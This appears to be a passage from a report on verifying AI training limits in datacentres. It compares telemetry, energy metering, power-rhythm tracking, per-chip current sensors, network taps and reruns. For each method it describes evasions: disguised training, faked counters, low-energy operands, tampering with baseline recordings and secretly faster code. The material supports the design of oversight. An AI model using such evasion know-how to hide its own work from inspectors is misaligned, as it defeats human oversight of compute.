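| Rerunning declared work | Whether a job gives the recorded result | Inspector, with the operator's files | Not in the proposals discussed here |

Telemetry is the easiest data to collect. Software on the server reads measurements from the chip, such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, and sends them to the inspector. A classifier fitted to labelled examples then flags each stretch of readings that looks like training.

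Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. On a family the classifier had not seen, its accuracy averaged 92.2 per cent, including attacks that exploited knowledge of the classifier. On the hardest cases, accuracy was 43 to 87 per cent.

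The false-positive rate before the disguises was about 3 per cent. If that rate held in the example hall, an honest operator running only inference would appear to be training about 3 per cent of the time. That is almost exactly the share a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need, so inspectors could not rely on a simple count of suspicious readings.

These tests disguised the work but did not falsify the counter readings. An operator with full control of a server could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that protected hardware prevents tampering with the counters, so their results apply more to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to an inspector monitoring that company.

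### Converting energy into arithmetic

Inspectors can avoid the problem of false counters by using their own electricity meter. In principle, the inspector measures the energy used, subtracts what the equipment uses when idle, and divides the rest by the energy per operation. If the result is larger than the declared number of operations, the operator ran more operations than it declared.

The division is the weak step because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an A100. Multiplying 32-bit numbers used up to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about 25 times the 0.786 picojoules used to multiply 8-bit zeros. Even within one 16-bit format, FP16, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others. Power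 draw without any declared work also varied, from 63 W for a cold card to 96 W just after heavy work.

An operator can exploit this range by running the declared work on numbers that take little energy to multiply and using the saved energy for other work. Kimpson and colleagues built such an attack. Two runs performed the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one also did hidden 8-bit work equal to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's peak 16-bit capacity.

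They also calculated the maximum amount of hidden work consistent with an energy reading, and how much additional information would lower that maximum. The table applies their shares to the example hall, assuming that an H100 behaves like an A100 and that every chip has its own meter. Each row includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of peak | Equivalent for the hall in 90 days |
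|---|---|---|
| Energy used, and the declared number format | 1.16 | 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the two real language-model calculations measured | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The chip was never cold during the period | 0.059 | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

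The first share can exceed 1 because 8-bit work runs twice as fast as 16-bit work. The hidden run in the example uses a 0.013 share of peak capacity, so even the last row leaves room for more than four such runs. The second row also depends on knowing the clock speed, and its share stays near 1 if the clock speed is unknown. No deployable method can yet confirm the clock speed from outside the chip.

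These are worst cases that combine the least compute-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least compute-intensive hidden work. The paper does not show that one schedule could achieve all three. In the first row, for instance, the true value is between the 0.41 that the attack achieved and 1.16.

Only a small part of this uncertainty comes from the meter. Kimpson and colleagues set its random noise to zero but allowed for a 5 per cent error in its readings of power without declared work, which widened that range from 33 to 41 W. Suppose the hall runs at its full 125 MW for 90 days, using 270 GWh. A meter with an error of 0.5 per cent, which I assume here and is ordinary for a commercial meter, would be off by about 1.4 GWh. At the A100's rates of energy use, the hidden run would use between 2 GWh (FP16 zeros) and 7 GWh (the less energy-intensive of the language-model calculations),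 so the meter might just detect it. But the declared work alone could legitimately use anywhere from 94 to 187 GWh, depending on the numbers that the chips multiply. That range is nearly 70 times the meter's error, so a better meter would barely help.

Ordinary engineering choices widen the range further. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a finding that an H100 server's energy use changed significantly with batch size, the number of examples processed at once. A meter on the building's supply would also include cooling and electrical losses. Kimpson and colleagues read the A100's internal energy counter and do not extend their calculation to a whole facility.

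### The rhythm of training

Power use can also reveal what kind of work chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. Power drops during each exchange, producing a regular rhythm that a meter on the whole facility can record. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar tracking method to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. With a meter that takes two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

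Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the tracker. In its strongest form, this hid up to 73 per cent of the windows, but at least 87 per cent of such runs still set off an alarm within a day. The disguise also made learning less efficient, and in small experiments it took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. With that increase, a run that would normally take 10^25 FLOP would need 6 to 12 per cent of the hall's declared work instead of 3.25 per cent, which would make it easier to find with other checks.

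All the power data came from a simulation in which the training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power. That resembles an operator who uses the whole hall for 70 hours. The data are of little use for judging whether an operator who trains on 3,251 chips for 90 days would be detected, because the hidden run would look like the small training runs already present in the simulated "innocent" facility, which together account for 5 per cent of peak power.

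### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor on one chip's power cable avoids this dilution. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, for five seconds at a time. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it was not trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters.

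They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. When trained on three of the disguises, the classifier detected the remaining one at least 99 per cent of the time in all but one case. In that case, the disguise was to update only a small set of added parameters and run inference before and after each update. The classifier detected this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule for the power dip raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

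*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead describes a way to detect any departure from the declared work. Inspectors first use a sensor to record the chip's supply current during each kind of declared work, and software learns what those recordings have in common. They use separate recordings to set the alarm threshold. They then leave the sensor running and investigate whatever triggers the alarm.

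On one H200 running a small, 168-million-parameter model, this method caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, including some that lasted only five seconds. The typical detection delay was three seconds. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is good for one chip, but at that rate a hall with 100,000 sensors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, and the operator may have started an innocent new job.

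The initial recordings of declared work, which set the alarm threshold, are an obvious target for tampering. If inspectors leave out a kind of declared work, they will usually notice because the system raises constant alarms. But if the operator secretly trains during the recordings, the system can miss later training without any warning. In the experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one disguised run, even though the system still caught ordinary training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings, repeat them on several days, and test the system with disguised training. The experiment did not include an operator who adapted the disguise to the detector, and a company that serves many models would have far more kinds of work to record.

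*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses one sensor per chip. If inspectors fitted sensors to only a random few chips in a hall, the operator could see which chips had them and train on the others. Inspectors could instead fit a sensor to every chip and later analyse the recordings from a random sample. If a hidden training run used 3,251 chips, a sample of 71 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

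### Network records

Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users mainly receives and sends text, so network records can distinguish training from answering users. Operators can easily edit their traffic logs, so Baker and colleagues propose taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare the copied data, which can include program code, with the declared job. The taps and the analysis still need development, and the strongest versions would require new hardware beside the chips.

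A simpler proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is to limit the network. Inspectors would divide the hall into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Suppose each chip generates 1,400 tokens a second, as in the earlier table, at 4 bytes per token. The group would need to send only about 0.7 MB a second. At that rate, sending one full set of 16-bit training updates for the same 7-billion-parameter model, about 14 GB, would take more than five hours. An ordinary large training run exchanges updates every second or so.

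A group could still train a model on its own, but at 40 per cent utilisation its 128 H100s would perform only 3.9 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, below even the draft treaty's limit. The main threat to this approach is training software that communicates less often, and the proposal lists progress in such methods among the core difficulties of verification.

### Rerunning declared work

Substitution leaves the total unchanged, so inspectors need evidence that the declared jobs really took place. The usual proposal is to repeat a small part of them:

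1. During each job, the operator saves the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every file so that nobody can change it later.
2. The inspectors choose some intervals between snapshots at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust starts from one snapshot and repeats the work up to the next.
4. The inspectors compare the result with the saved snapshot, allowing for small differences in rounding.

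If 3.25 per cent of the declared intervals are fabricated, a sample of 71 intervals has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one fabricated interval. If each interval is one chip-hour, the inspectors would repeat 71 chip-hours of computation out of the hall's 216 million.

A careful operator could avoid inventing jobs by declaring slow code and secretly running a faster version that gives the same answers. Every rerun would then succeed, and a saving of 3.25 per cent would free the 70 hours needed for the hidden run. That saving is plausible because software settings alone can slow a cluster by 8 to 12 per cent.

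To close this gap, Baker and colleagues suggest crediting each job only with the time that efficient code would need:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)

The operation counts here exclude repeated operations. If inspectors think the best achievable utilisation is 40 per cent, the hall's declared work accounts for all 216 million chip-hours. If they think it is 45 per cent, the same work accounts for only 192 million, and an honest operator has to explain the other 24 million. The hidden run uses only 7 million, so inspectors have to know the achievable utilisation to within about one percentage point, and it differs between models and clusters. Baker and colleagues propose helping honest operators make their code more efficient, perhaps with compensation, and monitoring the chips' physical signals for evidence of a faster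 method.

### Keeping the operator's secrets

Companies and governments have good reason to object to this monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text from the way a model divided its work internally. A sensor that can recognise hidden training might also help a rival copy a model. Rerunning is even more intrusive, because the trusted computer needs the model, the code and some of the data.

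One response is to collect less data. The counters that Rahman and Tajdari use do not include parameters or training data, and two power readings a second for a whole building contain far less detail than 10 million a second for one chip. But coarser data makes hidden work harder to detect.

Baker and colleagues propose keeping detailed data on site. As at nuclear facilities, inspectors would read the devices there under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample to look for unauthorised functions. For reruns, Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides have vetted and physically secured. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Reruns would take little computing time, but each side would have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with the chips,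 which a rival state may have made.
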